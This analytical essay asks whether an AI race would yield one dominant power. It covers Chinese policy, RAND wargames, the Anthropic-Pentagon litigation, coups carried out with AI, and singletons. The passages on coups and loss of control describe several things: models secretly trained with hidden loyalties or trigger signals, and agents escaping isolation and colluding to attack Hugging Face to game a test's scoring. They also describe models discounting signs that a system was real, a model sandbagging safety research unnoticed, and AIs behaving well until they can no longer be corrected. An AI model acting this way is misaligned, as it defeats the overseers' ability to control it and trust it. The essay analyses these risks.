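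### Is China racing or following?

China's civilian plans are harder to interpret because the phrase 通用人工智能 can mean either artificial general intelligence or general-purpose AI, such as a chatbot that can do many kinds of task. Rong and Hu avoided the ambiguity by switching to the English abbreviation "AGI" after first using the phrase, but most policy documents do not. In October 2025 Matthew Johnson, writing for the Jamestown Foundation, argued that AGI had quietly become central to Beijing's strategy. However, much of his evidence comes from documents that use the Chinese phrase and could just as well be about general-purpose AI.

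The Chinese government has set clearer targets for using AI. Its "AI+" plan of August 2025 aims for adoption rates of 70% by 2027 and 90% by 2030. A government that expected a single breakthrough to decide the competition would have little reason to set such targets. Kyle Chan, a researcher at RAND, found in February 2026 that Chinese policy documents rarely referred to AGI, and that Xi Jinping had not mentioned it at a Politburo study session on AI in April 2025.

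Rendall and colleagues conclude that China does not yet appear to be racing to superintelligence, and that neither China nor the United States shows the secrecy and control over technology that marked the nuclear arms race. They quote Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of Cambridge, who thinks that "US-associated actors" have almost entirely constructed the story of a Chinese race for lasting dominance. Much of the lobbying comes from technology companies, which gain from subsidies and light regulation if politicians fear China. Rendall and colleagues compare this with earlier arms races, in which groups with inside knowledge and something to sell exaggerated foreign threats. They also warn that the story could become true, because China might start racing if it believed that the Americans were.

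Some Chinese companies do say they want AGI. Liang Wenfeng, the founder of DeepSeek, has called it his company's destination, and the head of Zhipu has said much the same. Ó hÉigeartaigh also admits he cannot see into China's defence sector. A secret military programme would not appear in an adoption plan, although a very large one would need chips and electricity that foreign intelligence services might notice.

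Another reading is that China means to be a fast follower. It would let American companies pay for the expensive first attempts, copy what worked, and then try to use it more widely than the Americans did. This fits the adoption targets and Karl Mueller's suggestion that Chinese leaders might be content to let the Americans reach AGI first. Following makes sense only if a government expects second place to be bearable. If China's leaders have chosen this strategy freely, they probably do not expect a single winner.

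China's leaders may not have freely chosen to focus on copying and adoption. In January 2026 Lin Junyang, who led the team behind Alibaba's Qwen models, said that American laboratories had 10 to 100 times as much computing power as Chinese ones. With a tenth of the chips, even a government that badly wanted to be first might choose the same strategy because it had no better option. If the shortage ends, a government that prefers to follow would go on spreading AI through the economy, while one that wants to lead would concentrate its chips in a few enormous training runs.

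### Two Moonshots

Exercises can show how people advise a president when they think a race is under way. *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) describes *Two Moonshots*, an exercise that RAND ran six times. Participants played senior officials advising the US president, and someone acted as the national security adviser.

The players first read intelligence reports that the Chinese Communist Party had decided to spend $200 billion on reaching AGI within 12 months. In the second round, a leading American company claimed it had already reached AGI and asked for government support. The players had to judge whether either claim was true. They often recommended more investment and looser rules on energy, and some looked for ways to give AI companies access to classified data.

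Players who thought that AGI would give a first-mover advantage favoured a more aggressive response that would have bypassed the government's normal procedures. Players who worried more about falling behind than about threats to humanity wanted to speed up American AI or hold back China's. Those who put more weight on safety were willing to give up some of the American advantage for an understanding with Beijing. The group did not agree that AGI would bring a decisive advantage. Players wanted the government to be able to find out quickly whether it would bring a lasting one, which suggests that many of them did not know.

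Belief in a first-mover advantage may well cause aggressive advice, but RAND's exercise can't establish this because RAND did not assign the beliefs. Someone who already wanted to confront China might have found the first-mover argument attractive for that reason. A future exercise could test this by telling half of its groups that experts expect the advantage to last six months, telling the others that it will be permanent, and comparing their recommendations.

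The scenario also started from a Chinese crash programme, so it cannot show whether officials would have expected one. No player represented China or risked a real war. According to Girven, of RAND, the wider series had included 52 two-hour exercises, with nine scenarios and more than 1,400 player hours, and was meant for preparation rather than prediction. That is about 13 players per exercise, so if the six runs were typical, their findings rest on the views of roughly 80 people.

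### What security leaders told OpenAI

Pruet and colleagues asked current and former officials what they expected. Their paper thanks 18 people, including a former deputy national security adviser, retired generals and senior managers of the American nuclear weapons laboratories. None of the interviewees said they could confidently predict how AI would change international security. Jack Shanahan, a retired general who had run the Pentagon's AI centre, described decision-makers caught between claims that AI would end the human race and claims that it could not add four-digit numbers.

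Pat Fitch, a deputy director at Los Alamos, came closest to describing a single winner. Fitch thought getting there first mattered most, and that a country that quietly used AI to develop fusion power or a $500 electric car could "own the economy of the world". Neil Thompson of MIT instead imagined inventions appearing in many new places at once, upsetting the balance of power because no one country controlled them. Many of the others thought adopting AI well would be decisive.

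The paper explains why these views lead to different policies. As in the earlier example of a declining state, a laggard is better off waiting if the leader's capabilities improve gradually with more computing power, but has a stronger reason to attack if they jump. The leader wants to keep its lead in both cases, because AI is useful even without a military threat. Pruet and colleagues also describe a middle case, "spiky" AI, which is extraordinary in a few fields, such as hacking, and ordinary in others.

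Their example of a jump concerns planning. Some military moves look good but turn out badly many decisions later, as when an army reorganises its supply lines and leaves itself exposed. Suppose an AI must plan ten decisions ahead to see the danger. Improving from five to nine won't help it avoid the trap, but reaching ten will. A small lead in computing power might then bring a sudden advantage. The argument is strongest if most traps have about the same depth. If some lie four decisions ahead and others forty, an AI will avoid a few more of them with each improvement, and its advantage will grow gradually.

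The interviews have limits. All 18 interviewees worked at American institutions, and one was OpenAI's own chief economist. An AI company chose whom to interview and which remarks to print, and it did not count how many people held each view. The paper appeared in February 2026, before that year's discoveries in cryptography and most of its serious AI security incidents, so some interviewees may have changed their minds.

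Pruet and colleagues nevertheless suspect that uncertainty has produced a "false stability", in which leaders put off expensive decisions because nobody knows whether AI will bring a decisive advantage. This matters for all the evidence about governments, because a government that does little may be undecided rather than sceptical, and could move quickly once it made up its mind. The Federation of American Scientists (FAS, 2026) reported on a meeting with two members of Congress at which experts were also uncertain about timing. They thought the dangers would grow as AI became more capable, rather than depend on reaching a single milestone called AGI, and panellists warned against treating competition with China as a simple race.

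### Talks that do not slow anyone down

The two governments began to talk in 2026. At a summit in Washington that September, Trump and Xi agreed to hold the new dialogue, set up a channel for reporting AI incidents, and speed up work on military crisis communications. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reported that the summit produced no major breakthroughs.

Before Trump and Xi's third meeting of the year, in Shenzhen in November, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he expected the two countries to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release. *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026) also noted that Trump had been reluctant in September to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership. *US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China* (2026) reported that the dialogue contains no commitment to slow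 AI development. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) pointed out that neither government had said publicly who would staff the incident channel or what would happen after an alert.

After the Shenzhen meeting, Bessent told CNBC that Trump and Xi had agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 21 November 2026). This goes further than Xi's 2024 agreement with President Biden, which covered only decisions to use nuclear weapons. But this account of the new agreement comes from one official's spoken remarks, and "involve" could mean anything from approving every shot to switching a system on.

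None of these steps requires either side to give up its chance of winning. A warning channel is useful whether or not the two governments expect a single winner, because both would want to know if a strange cyberattack was an accident. The talks show that each government fears accidents and misunderstandings, but very little about whether either expects to dominate the other.

Chinese state media and commentators thought Washington wanted the talks because it feared that China was getting ahead, not because of any danger, Asia Times (2026) reported in July. They cited China's new AI partnerships with 28 countries, mostly in the Global South. This may mean that Beijing measures success by how many customers and allies it has. In September, after the summit, the Chinese government called the dialogue an "important pathway" for advancing AI, according to The Express Tribune (2026).

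### Limits from companies, principles from Britain

The strongest proposal for restraint in late 2026 came from a company, OpenAI. On 30 November, according to The Next Web, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed that AI developers agree to limit how far their models may exceed human ability. The limits would rise over time, and a developer would have to show that it had adequate safeguards before passing each one. Altman and Brockman said they would rather never build superintelligence than give up human control.

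A limit requires a measurement, and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text and is lower for better models. Perplexity is 1 divided by the geometric average of the probabilities the model gave to the words that actually came next. If a model gave two successive words probabilities of 1/2 and 1/8, the geometric average is 1/4 and the perplexity is 4, the same as for a choice among four equally likely words.

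Jared Kaplan of Anthropic replied on 4 December. He published Anthropic's figures and offered to work with OpenAI, but argued that perplexity misses much of what makes a model capable and is easy to game. A perplexity limit would also push developers towards reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for completing tasks. A model trained this way can become much better at hacking or research without predicting text any better, so it could become more dangerous while staying within the limit.

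An effective limit would shrink any lead. Suppose one company reaches the limit three months before its rival and needs four months to prove that its safeguards are adequate. The rival will have caught up before the leader can move on. Executives who expected the first company with superintelligence to rule the world, and cared mainly about being that company, would have little reason to propose such a limit. They might still propose it if they thought losing control was the greater danger, or if they doubted anybody would accept the plan. The proposal covers only companies that agree to it, and Chinese developers might not.

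Britain has no realistic chance of winning an AI race against the United States and China, and its government has concentrated on keeping AI under human control. On the day of OpenAI's proposal, the prime minister, Andy Burnham, called on countries to agree that humans must always stay in charge, and warned that AI might soon improve itself without human direction. His office said Britain would use its 2027 G20 presidency to seek a "Manchester Compact" on human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial uses.

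The United States and China both belong to the G20, so the compact could in principle include both leading AI powers. But G20 agreements are not legally binding, and Burnham has indicated that international principles should come before a British AI law. Countries could also sign the compact and keep racing, as long as they kept people in charge of their AI.

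## Who would hold the power?

Dominance won through an AI race could end up with a government, a company, a small group inside either, or the AI system itself. Each would need computing power, the best models, weapons, and soldiers or machines that obey it. In the United States, none of them has all of these yet, and in 2026 private companies, not the government, owned the leading American models. Strategists tend to write as if "the United States" or "China" would win the race, without specifying which people would give the orders.

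| Candidate | What it already has | What it lacks | Who could stop it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Government | Weapons, soldiers and police | Frontier models of its own, and most of the computing power | Courts, legislators, voters, AI companies, soldiers who refuse orders |
| Company | Models, engineers, and data centres that it owns or rents | Weapons and armed forces | The government, its chip and cloud suppliers, its own staff |
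| Small group | Senior posts in a government or company | The cooperation of everybody else | Colleagues, for as long as the group needs them |
| AI system | Speed, skill and the ability to run as many copies | Computers that nobody can switch off, and physical force | Its operators, if they notice in time, and other states |

In China the first two candidates are less distinct, because the Communist Party has more ways to make a company comply and no independent court can stop it.

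### What can a government demand?

The best test of an American government's power over an AI company was the dispute in 2026 between Anthropic and the Pentagon (which the Trump administration calls the Department of War). Defence and intelligence agencies had used the company's Claude models since 2024. In autumn 2025 the Pentagon told Anthropic to drop its limits on military use and accept a contract that allowed "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of the limits but kept those on lethal autonomous warfare and on mass surveillance of Americans. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous warfare and that existing law had not anticipated what AI could do in mass surveillance.

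In *Anthropic PBC v. U.S. Department of War* (2026), the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California recounts that on 24 February Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to agree. If it refused, he would label it a supply-chain risk, a category Congress created to keep saboteurs out of military systems, or he might use the Defense Production Act to compel it to provide Claude without the limits. The court pointed out that he was threatening to treat the company either as a danger to national security or as essential to it.

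Anthropic refused. President Trump then ordered every federal agency to stop using its products, and Hegseth told military contractors to end all commercial dealings with it. The formal designation followed on 3 March. The next morning the Pentagon official negotiating with Amodei emailed him a draft contract and wrote, "I think we are very close here."

Two courts then reached different conclusions about two designations made under different laws. In August the California district court ruled that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its criticism and had given it no chance to respond beforehand. The law Hegseth had used also did not let him exclude a company from other agencies, or forbid contractors to do unrelated business with it. But nobody disputed that the Pentagon could choose its own supplier. Anthropic's lawyer had said at a hearing in the other case that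 the government could decline to buy the model if it was unsuitable, according to Bloomberg Law's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026).

In September the D.C. Circuit ruled two to one for the government in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026). *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the majority found "ample support" for the Pentagon's view that keeping Claude in its systems was a security risk. The majority thought the Pentagon had acted because Anthropic refused a contract term, not because the company favoured more regulation of AI, and left it to the president and the defence secretary to weigh the risks.

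That ruling may not last. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, arguing that the decision exposes companies to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands (summarised in Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*). Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, criticised the judges for relying on a dictionary when Congress's words pointed to a different kind of threat. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the full court to take the case because it has reversed rulings for the executive in three major cases since 2018.

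For now, the government can refuse to buy from an AI company and keep its products out of military systems, but if the California ruling stands, it cannot punish the company for its opinions. Neither court had to decide whether the government can force a developer to hand over a model or train one to its specifications, because Hegseth did not carry out his threat to use the Defense Production Act. In a race for superintelligence, that would be the most important question. Hegseth could do without Claude because, as he told Anthropic, he had many other vendors. If one company were a year ahead of the rest, a president would have much more reason to take it over than to boycott it.

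There was already a hint of this in April, when senior White House officials were discussing how to work with Anthropic on Mythos, its new model for cybersecurity, while the government was defending its ban in court. News reports said that the National Security Agency had begun using the model.

The courts were also slow. Almost seven months passed between Trump's order and the appeal ruling. If AI had been making research ten times as fast, those months would have brought nearly six years of ordinary progress. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* compares this kind of acceleration to a century with the same technological advances but with everyone awake for only an hour and 40 minutes a day. Judges are more cautious in wartime, too. The Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* records that when the appeals court refused in April to suspend the designation,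 it contrasted the "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" with the danger of judges managing how the Pentagon obtained AI during a war.

### What a company controls

The Pentagon said it feared that Anthropic could disable Claude, or change its behaviour, during a military operation. The California court found no evidence for this. Claude runs on systems that belong to the Pentagon or its contractors. Anthropic cannot see what military users type, and it cannot alter a model or shut it down after delivery. The two disputed limits were only contract terms, which the company had no technical means of enforcing. The government eventually conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model.

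A company has more influence before delivery, when it trains the model. According to Stanciuc, the D.C. Circuit noted that restrictions built into Claude had more than once stopped it from doing what government users asked. This is compatible with the California court's findings, because a developer that can't steer a delivered model from a distance has still decided in advance what the model will refuse to do. In principle, the developer could also have trained the model to do something harmful when a particular signal appeared. The Pentagon and its cloud providers test each new Claude model before using it, but they may miss a signal that no tester thinks to try.

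This falls far short of what a company would need to dominate a country. Its data centres stand on some state's territory, and that state can send in the police or cut off the power. To prevent that, the company would have to build an army without the government noticing, disable the government's army with a cyberattack, or win over people inside the government. It might also become indispensable. A government that ran its armed forces, tax offices and power grid on one company's models would find it hard to say no to that company, though the company still could not command soldiers.

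Todd Blanche, the acting attorney general, argued in an April post quoted by MeriTalk that military control belongs to the president and the Pentagon, "not a tech company". That principle is hard to dispute in a democracy. But if a company is not allowed to limit what a government does with AI, somebody else has to, because the danger may come from the people giving the orders.

### A few people and many machines

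"AI-Enabled Coups" (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, explains how a few people could use AI to take over a country. Anyone who has tried to seize power has needed help from people who could refuse. When hardliners tried to take control in Moscow in August 1991, an elite KGB unit refused to storm the Russian parliament, and the coup collapsed within days. If machines can do the work of soldiers, officials and engineers, plotters need the cooperation of far fewer people.

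Suppose a coup needs the help of 20 officers, and each has an independent 80% chance of going along with it. The chance that all 20 agree is about 1%. If automation cuts the number needed to three, the chance rises to 51%. In practice, a coup can survive a few refusals, and officers' decisions are not fully independent because each watches what the others do. Copies of a single AI model would be far less independent. A thousand robots that run the same software will probably all obey or all refuse, so whoever trained the model has in effect decided for all of them.

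Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar describe several ways a person or small group might use AI to seize power. A head of state could openly commission AI systems that put loyalty to the leader above the law. This might not look like a plot at first, since armies already answer to a commander-in-chief. Someone inside an AI company could secretly train a model to serve them. If that model helped build its successors, it could pass on this loyalty, which could eventually reach the weapons that the company's customers bought. Or a few people could keep the most capable models for themselves and use them to plan, hack and design weapons at a level nobody else could match.

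In each case the group needs control over a model's training or instructions, enough chips to run it on a large scale, and some way to use force. Engineers who know how to look for hidden loyalties in models could stop the group, as could officers who insist on keeping humans in important posts. Davidson and his co-authors want developers to build models that refuse to help with a coup, and independent auditors to check for secret loyalties. They also want several institutions to have access to the strongest models, so that no single office has them to itself.

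Buying military AI from several developers is another safeguard, but only if no single supplier's machines could carry out a coup alone. Suppose each of three suppliers independently has a 10% chance of supplying a secretly disloyal model. If a coup would need all three suppliers' machines, the chance that they are all disloyal is 0.1%, compared with 10% for an army that relied on one supplier. But if any one supplier's machines could seize the capital alone, the chance that at least one is disloyal rises to 27%. An army would have to divide its systems so that the others could stop any one of them, much as some governments keep a separate guard force near the palace.

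The Anthropic dispute touched on the same problem. A contract for "all lawful uses" would not authorise a coup, but a model can't be much of a safeguard if it accepts its commander's word for what is lawful. A soldier ordered to fire on protesters can refuse and argue about it later in court. A company could train its model to refuse as well, but that would give the company something like the veto that Hegseth objected to. A legislature could write the rules for refusal so that neither the president nor the company decided alone, but the model would still have to recognise an illegal order.

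A robot coup is impossible for now because armed forces still consist overwhelmingly of people. AI could sooner help with the clerical work of a coup, such as producing propaganda or reading officers' messages to find out who is loyal. Even so, MacAskill and Moorhouse want safeguards in place before an intelligence explosion starts. They would make politicians and AI executives more accountable, spread data centres and chip production across several democracies, and keep frontier AI available to many parties. Some of these measures would make a lead harder to keep, since each extra party with access gives spies another target. A government that wants both a large lead over China and protection from its own leaders will have to trade some of one for the other.

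### Winning the race and losing control

A coup by a few people succeeds only if the AI does what they want. A state that hopes to dominate the world through superintelligence also needs the docile machine that I. J. Good pictured. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* describes an opposing camp that expects equally fast progress but doubts that anyone will learn to control such a system in time. This camp therefore foresees that humans will go extinct or permanently lose power.

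A state could win the race and then lose control to its own AI. To turn its lead into dominance before rivals responded, it would let AI do the research, run the factories and plan the operations, with little human checking because checking takes time. Developers train an AI by rewarding work that scores well, rather than by programming its aims directly, so it may learn to pursue high scores or something else that happened to produce them. If its aims differed from the state's, it could better achieve them by behaving well until nobody could correct it. By the time the government discovered the difference, the AI would be running its army, and the rivals that might have helped fight the AI would already have lost their own armies.

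Humans could lose control without an AI revolt if AI replaced people in one job after another until the humans nominally in charge no longer understood the institutions they led. A successful coup would make both a revolt and this gradual loss of control more likely, because the plotters would have pushed aside officials and engineers who might have opposed them and who could have supervised the AI.

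To hold power by itself, an AI would need copies on computers that nobody could switch off, and either people willing to act for it or weapons. It might not need to steal the weapons if a government had already put it in charge of them.

In 2026 AI systems did escape their developers' limits, though on a much smaller scale. OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face in July while taking a cybersecurity test. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, investigated in August and found that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had been communicating on an unapproved message board. About 700 of them joined the attack. They seem to have attacked mainly to find out how OpenAI scored the test.

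Anthropic reported in September that its models had broken into real outside systems four times during security tests. Testers had told the models that they were in a simulation, but a misconfiguration had connected them to the internet. The models discounted signs that their surroundings were real. Anthropic called this reckless, though it found no attempt by the models to hide what they had done.

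A less visible failure may matter more to a state in a race. OpenAI reported in November that its GPT-6 Astra model had done worse work on some safety research without disclosing it. On matched coding tasks, the model completed about 10% of the graded items when the work was framed as safety research and about 16% when it was framed as capabilities research. The gap was associated with the model's ethical doubts about the work, and OpenAI's monitors mostly missed it. A government in a hurry would probably use AI to check whether the next AI was safe, and might not notice if the checks were poor.

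These incidents fall far short of taking over a country. The agents that attacked Hugging Face were trying to get better test results, left evidence that investigators could follow, and ran on computers that OpenAI could switch off. To take over a country, an AI would have to pursue one aim for months, hide it from many organisations at once, survive attempts to shut it down, and command enough force to beat an army. The incidents are better evidence that containment fails and that hundreds of agents can cooperate without permission. Those conditions would help an AI take over a country, but they don't show that any AI has that goal.

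Experts disagree about how large the risk is. In a talk in Toronto in November, Paul Christiano said he saw "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next three years", because models are learning to game the way people grade them. In an essay published the same month, "The missing quadrant in responses to AI", Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan agreed that AI will keep improving quickly and may automate AI research. But they do not assume that this leads to superintelligence, and they expect human and organisational change to set the pace of AI's effects. *The three main doctrines* describes a still more sceptical view, the "replacement doctrine", which holds that AI will take over many jobs but will neither escape human control nor let one actor overpower the rest.

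The argument about organisations is strong in ordinary times. An AI can't seize an army that has not yet learned to use it, and armies learn slowly. But they are slow partly by choice, and a government that feared defeat could decide to stop being careful. Hegseth's 30-day target for adopting new models was a small step in that direction. So the risk depends on how much authority people give AI, and how fast, as well as on how clever it becomes.

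### Eight possible outcomes

Most geopolitical forecasts still focus on countries. The 2025 RAND report *How Artificial General Intelligence Could Affect the Rise and Fall of Nations*, by Pavel, Ke and colleagues, used interviews with 26 experts to develop eight outcomes of AGI, sorted by who gains power. RAND's *How AI Could Affect the Rise and Fall of Nations* (2025), a newsletter for policymakers, introduced three of them as Cold War 2, The New '90s and The Corked Bottle. The first name recalls a world with two superpowers, the second recalls a decade in which the United States had no equal, and the third suggests that someone has kept AGI contained.

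The eight outcomes are illustrations, and 26 interviews cannot show how likely each one is. The outcomes are still useful for planning, because a policy that works in only one of them is risky. But it also matters who holds power within the winning country. American dominance like that of the 1990s would be very different if a company's founder or a president with a private army of machines controlled it, rather than an elected government.

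Rivals would care about the difference too. Suppose Washington promised Beijing that it would not use its lead to threaten China. The promise would be worth little if a company controlled the models, a faction could take them over, or nobody fully controlled them. The Chinese government would have to judge both whether Washington was sincere and whether it had enough control to keep its promise.

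## Would a singleton end military competition?

Suppose a government has won the AI race, its AI obeys it, and nobody inside the country can take that AI away. The government still has to decide whether to use its advantage against the rest of the world. If it does, its best argument will probably be that only rule by one power can permanently end wars and arms races.

### From advantage to rule

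Dialogue Review's *Superintelligent takeover* summarises several reasons Bostrom gave in *Superintelligence* why a human organisation might hold back. One is that people dislike risk. Few would bet everything they own on a coin toss that might double it, because a second fortune is worth less to them than the first. Suppose a government values territory by its square root, so that doubling its land makes it only 1.41 times as valuable. If failure would cost it everything, it should gamble on doubling its land only with at least a 71% chance of success. A machine that valued each extra acre equally would gamble if the chance were more than 50%. If success would instead leave each with ten times its original land, the government would need about a 32% chance and the machine only 10%.

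People's ambitions are also limited. A rich country may already have most of what its leaders want, whereas a machine told to produce as much of something as possible would always have a use for more resources.

Human groups also have factions. If 60% of a ruling group could shut out the other 40%, then 60% of the winners might be able to do the same again. After three rounds, less than 22% of the original group would be left in power. Members of the majority who expect to lose in a later round therefore have good reason to block the first.

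Bostrom thought a single AI would have no such internal divisions, but an AI system may consist of many agents that behave differently. Many of the OpenAI agents that were in contact before the attack on Hugging Face did not join it, though nothing suggests they objected. The online essay *Decision theory doesn’t prove that useful strong AIs will…* disputes the common argument that any useful AI must want unlimited resources. An AI might, for example, care only about the quality of the code it writes. The essay accepts that this is less reassuring for superintelligence, partly because people will give more capable systems broader tasks.

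The last reason is that an American first strike in the late 1940s would have killed huge numbers of people, and the public might not have supported it. Dialogue Review imagines a state that could disarm every other country without killing anyone or damaging anything. Moral objections and public opposition would probably do much less to stop a conquest like that. Leaders' past restraint is therefore weak evidence about what they would do if conquest caused almost no harm and met little opposition.

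### The case for a singleton

A singleton would, by definition, end competition between great powers, because it can prevent any threat to its supremacy and so has no military equals. It is much less obvious that a real government could meet this definition, or that people would be better off under one that did.

Bostrom argued that all singletons share the ability to solve global coordination problems. Arms races are one such problem, and they are expensive even if they never lead to war. An agency with power over both rivals could make them stop at the same time and could punish cheating.

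Bostrom also mentioned a race to colonise space, which Robin Hanson has modelled. Settlers who burn more resources to travel faster reach new places first, so competition favours the most wasteful settlers. A singleton could limit this waste by setting a speed limit.

Bostrom also argued that a singleton could prevent extreme inequality, which could arise if one state gained superintelligence and used it to harm everyone else or take their resources. But a state that did this might itself become the singleton, so the argument supports only a singleton that people set up beforehand, with rules for sharing the benefits.

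### The case against it

If a singleton goes bad, the whole civilisation does too. Suppose each government has a 10% chance of becoming a tyranny, independently of the others. In a world of ten states, one would be a tyranny on average, and the chance that all ten would be is one in ten billion. Under a singleton, the chance that everyone lives under tyranny is 10%.

The average share of people living under tyranny is the same in both worlds, but a world of many states has ways to correct its failures. Bostrom pointed out that a badly run state may fall behind its competitors, lose people to emigration, or face invasion. Its citizens can copy ideas from abroad and see that life could be better. East Germans, for example, could watch West German television, and in 1989 thousands of them left through Hungary, which helped bring down their government. Under a bad singleton, people would have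 no other state to learn from or flee to. A good singleton might keep a variety of societies as insurance, but a later ruler could abolish them.

Setting up a singleton by force could also cause the war it was meant to prevent. Suppose rivalry between states carries a 0.5% risk of catastrophic war each year, and an attempt at conquest carries a one-time risk of 20%. Rivalry would take about 45 years to reach the same cumulative risk, after which the conqueror could claim to have made the world safer. But if arms control could cut the yearly risk to 0.1%, reaching 20% would take more than 220 years. Both figures assume the conqueror is benign and never loses control. Bostrom added that trying to prevent a singleton can be dangerous too, as with a preventive attack on the leader.

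### Does a dominant power keep the peace?

No singleton has ever existed, so the nearest evidence comes from unipolarity, in which one state is much stronger than the rest but does not rule them. In *The Stability of a Unipolar World* (1999), the political scientist William Wohlforth argued that American dominance after the Cold War was durable and peaceful. He reasoned that no other state could hope to win a contest for leadership, so none would start one. The United States could also settle disputes between other major powers, because everybody knew that the side it backed would win. He thought the main danger was that the Americans might lose interest.

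Twelve years later Nuno Monteiro replied in *Unrest Assured* that the United States had fought four wars since 1990, in Kuwait, Kosovo, Afghanistan and Iraq. He agreed that war between great powers is impossible when there is only one. But a small state threatened by the only great power can't turn to another for protection. It also can't be sure that the dominant power will stay satisfied with the status quo. It may therefore build up its own forces, and the dominant power may attack to stop it. If the dominant power instead withdraws from the world, other states may fight each other.

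The first three rows below give Monteiro's figures, in which six great powers in one year count as six "great-power years". The last row divides the number of wars by the number of calendar years.

| | Multipolar, 1816–1945 | Bipolar, 1946–1989 | Unipolar, 1990–2011 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of great-power years spent at war | 18% | 16% | 59% |
| Wars involving a great power | 33 | 3 | 4 |
| Such wars per great-power year | 0.04 | 0.03 | 0.18 |
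| Such wars per calendar year | 0.25 | 0.07 | 0.18 |

Monteiro measures war by great-power years, and by that measure unipolarity is easily the most warlike system. By calendar years, the multipolar period was more warlike than the unipolar one, and the bipolar period was much less so. The great-power year is the right unit for measuring how often a great power's soldiers go to war, while the calendar year is better for measuring how often the world has a war involving a great power. Either way, four wars are too few to support a general law.

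Wohlforth (2012) called Monteiro's measure "a very convoluted way to say 'Iraq and Afghanistan'". He noted that the long struggles against insurgents in those two countries accounted for well over 90% of the casualties and costs of all American wars since 1990. He also wrote that the period since 1990 had been the most peaceful since the modern state system took shape in the seventeenth century, judging by the number of wars, the number of people killed and several other measures. He was writing ten years before Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine.

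Monteiro's theory describes the approach to a singleton but not life under one, because it no longer applies once the dominant power controls how every other state behaves abroad. A conqueror of the whole world could still face everywhere the problem that the United States faced in Iraq and Afghanistan, where it quickly overthrew the government and then spent years fighting people who rejected the new order.

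### World states and mutual restraint

In *Why a World State Is Inevitable* (2003), Alexander Wendt argues that history is moving towards a world state, which he defines as a global monopoly on the legitimate use of organised violence. In his view, war becomes more destructive as weapons improve, while people and nations keep struggling for recognition as equals. States first treat one another as enemies, then accept each other's sovereignty, then give up war, then promise to defend one another, and finally hand over the right to use force. He thinks each stage before the last is unstable.

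Conquest could create a world state faster, but Wendt doubts that such a state would last unless the conqueror recognised the conquered as full members. Otherwise they would eventually try to break away. He wrote that if the Axis powers had conquered the world in the Second World War, they too would have had to recognise their subjects or lose them.

*Why a World State is Democratically Necessary* (Wendt, 2015) put the expected wait for a world state at "100 or 200" years, up from an earlier 100. As evidence of the trend, Wendt cited an estimate that the world had 600,000 independent political units 5,000 years ago, compared with fewer than 200 states today. The number of states has risen since 1945, but he counts this in his favour because the new states represent peoples who have won recognition. He also allows for steps backwards and says his argument does not depend on the date, so it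 is hard to see what event would prove him wrong. *Wendt's Violation of the Constructivist Project* (Shannon, 2005) had objected that very little besides death is beyond the power of human free will.

Wendt's point about conquest could hold even if a world state isn't inevitable, but only if conquered people can revolt. An AI that could read every message and command an army of machines might leave them just as resentful but much less able to revolt.

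The world state Wendt has in mind could be limited to controlling organised violence. Today's states would keep their own schools, taxes and armed forces, much as American states keep their National Guards, but they would need permission from something like a stronger United Nations to use force. This arrangement would count as a singleton in Bostrom's sense only if the central authority could also control matters such as taxes and borders when it needed to.

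In *Bounding Power*, Daniel Deudney also thinks that security now requires a form of world government, but one whose members restrain each other. He fears despotism as much as war. He calls an order based on mutual restraint "negarchy", to distinguish it from anarchy and hierarchy. His historical example, described in *The Philadelphian system* (1995), is the American union from 1787 to 1861, when the states gave up some sovereignty without submitting to an all-powerful centre.

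The American union kept the peace between its states for more than seventy years, until a civil war killed more than 600,000 soldiers. The forces and local loyalties that let the states resist a tyrant also let eleven of them fight the federal government over slavery. A singleton whose members kept their own forces and loyalties would be less likely to become despotic but more likely to have a civil war.

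### What would the armed forces do?

A singleton's forces would have no foreign army to fight, but they would have to keep order. Military planners sometimes use a rule of thumb of 20 soldiers and police for every 1,000 people in a country with a serious insurgency. For a world of about eight billion people, that would be 160 million, several times the number of soldiers in the world today. A government that most people accepted would need far fewer. A conqueror would probably have to rely on machines, which is one reason AI makes world conquest more plausible than it was in 1945.

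Preventing rival AI projects might be harder than putting down a revolt, because a revolt needs many people, while a dangerous AI project might need only a few researchers and enough chips. If better methods keep cutting the computing needed for a given result to a third each year, a model that takes 100,000 chips to train today would take about 400 five years from now. Inspectors would have to look for projects in smaller and smaller buildings, or the singleton would have to stop people from looking for better methods. The singleton would then have replaced military competition with permanent policing of anyone who might restart it.

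A singleton could also split. Generals, regional governments or AI systems might disagree about who should rule next, and each might control part of the armed forces. Putting all the weapons under one command would make a civil war less likely, but whoever seized that command would control them all.

Settling space would eventually bring back outside rivals. Bostrom noted that several singletons could exist if they were too far apart to affect each other, but independent colonies within reach would be a threat. The nearest star is more than four light years away, so a government on Earth would wait over eight years for a reply to any order it sent there. A colony could invent a great deal in that time, especially if AI had sped up its research. To stay supreme, the singleton would have to forbid distant colonies or send only settlers or machines it expected to remain loyal for centuries.

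### Could it last forever?

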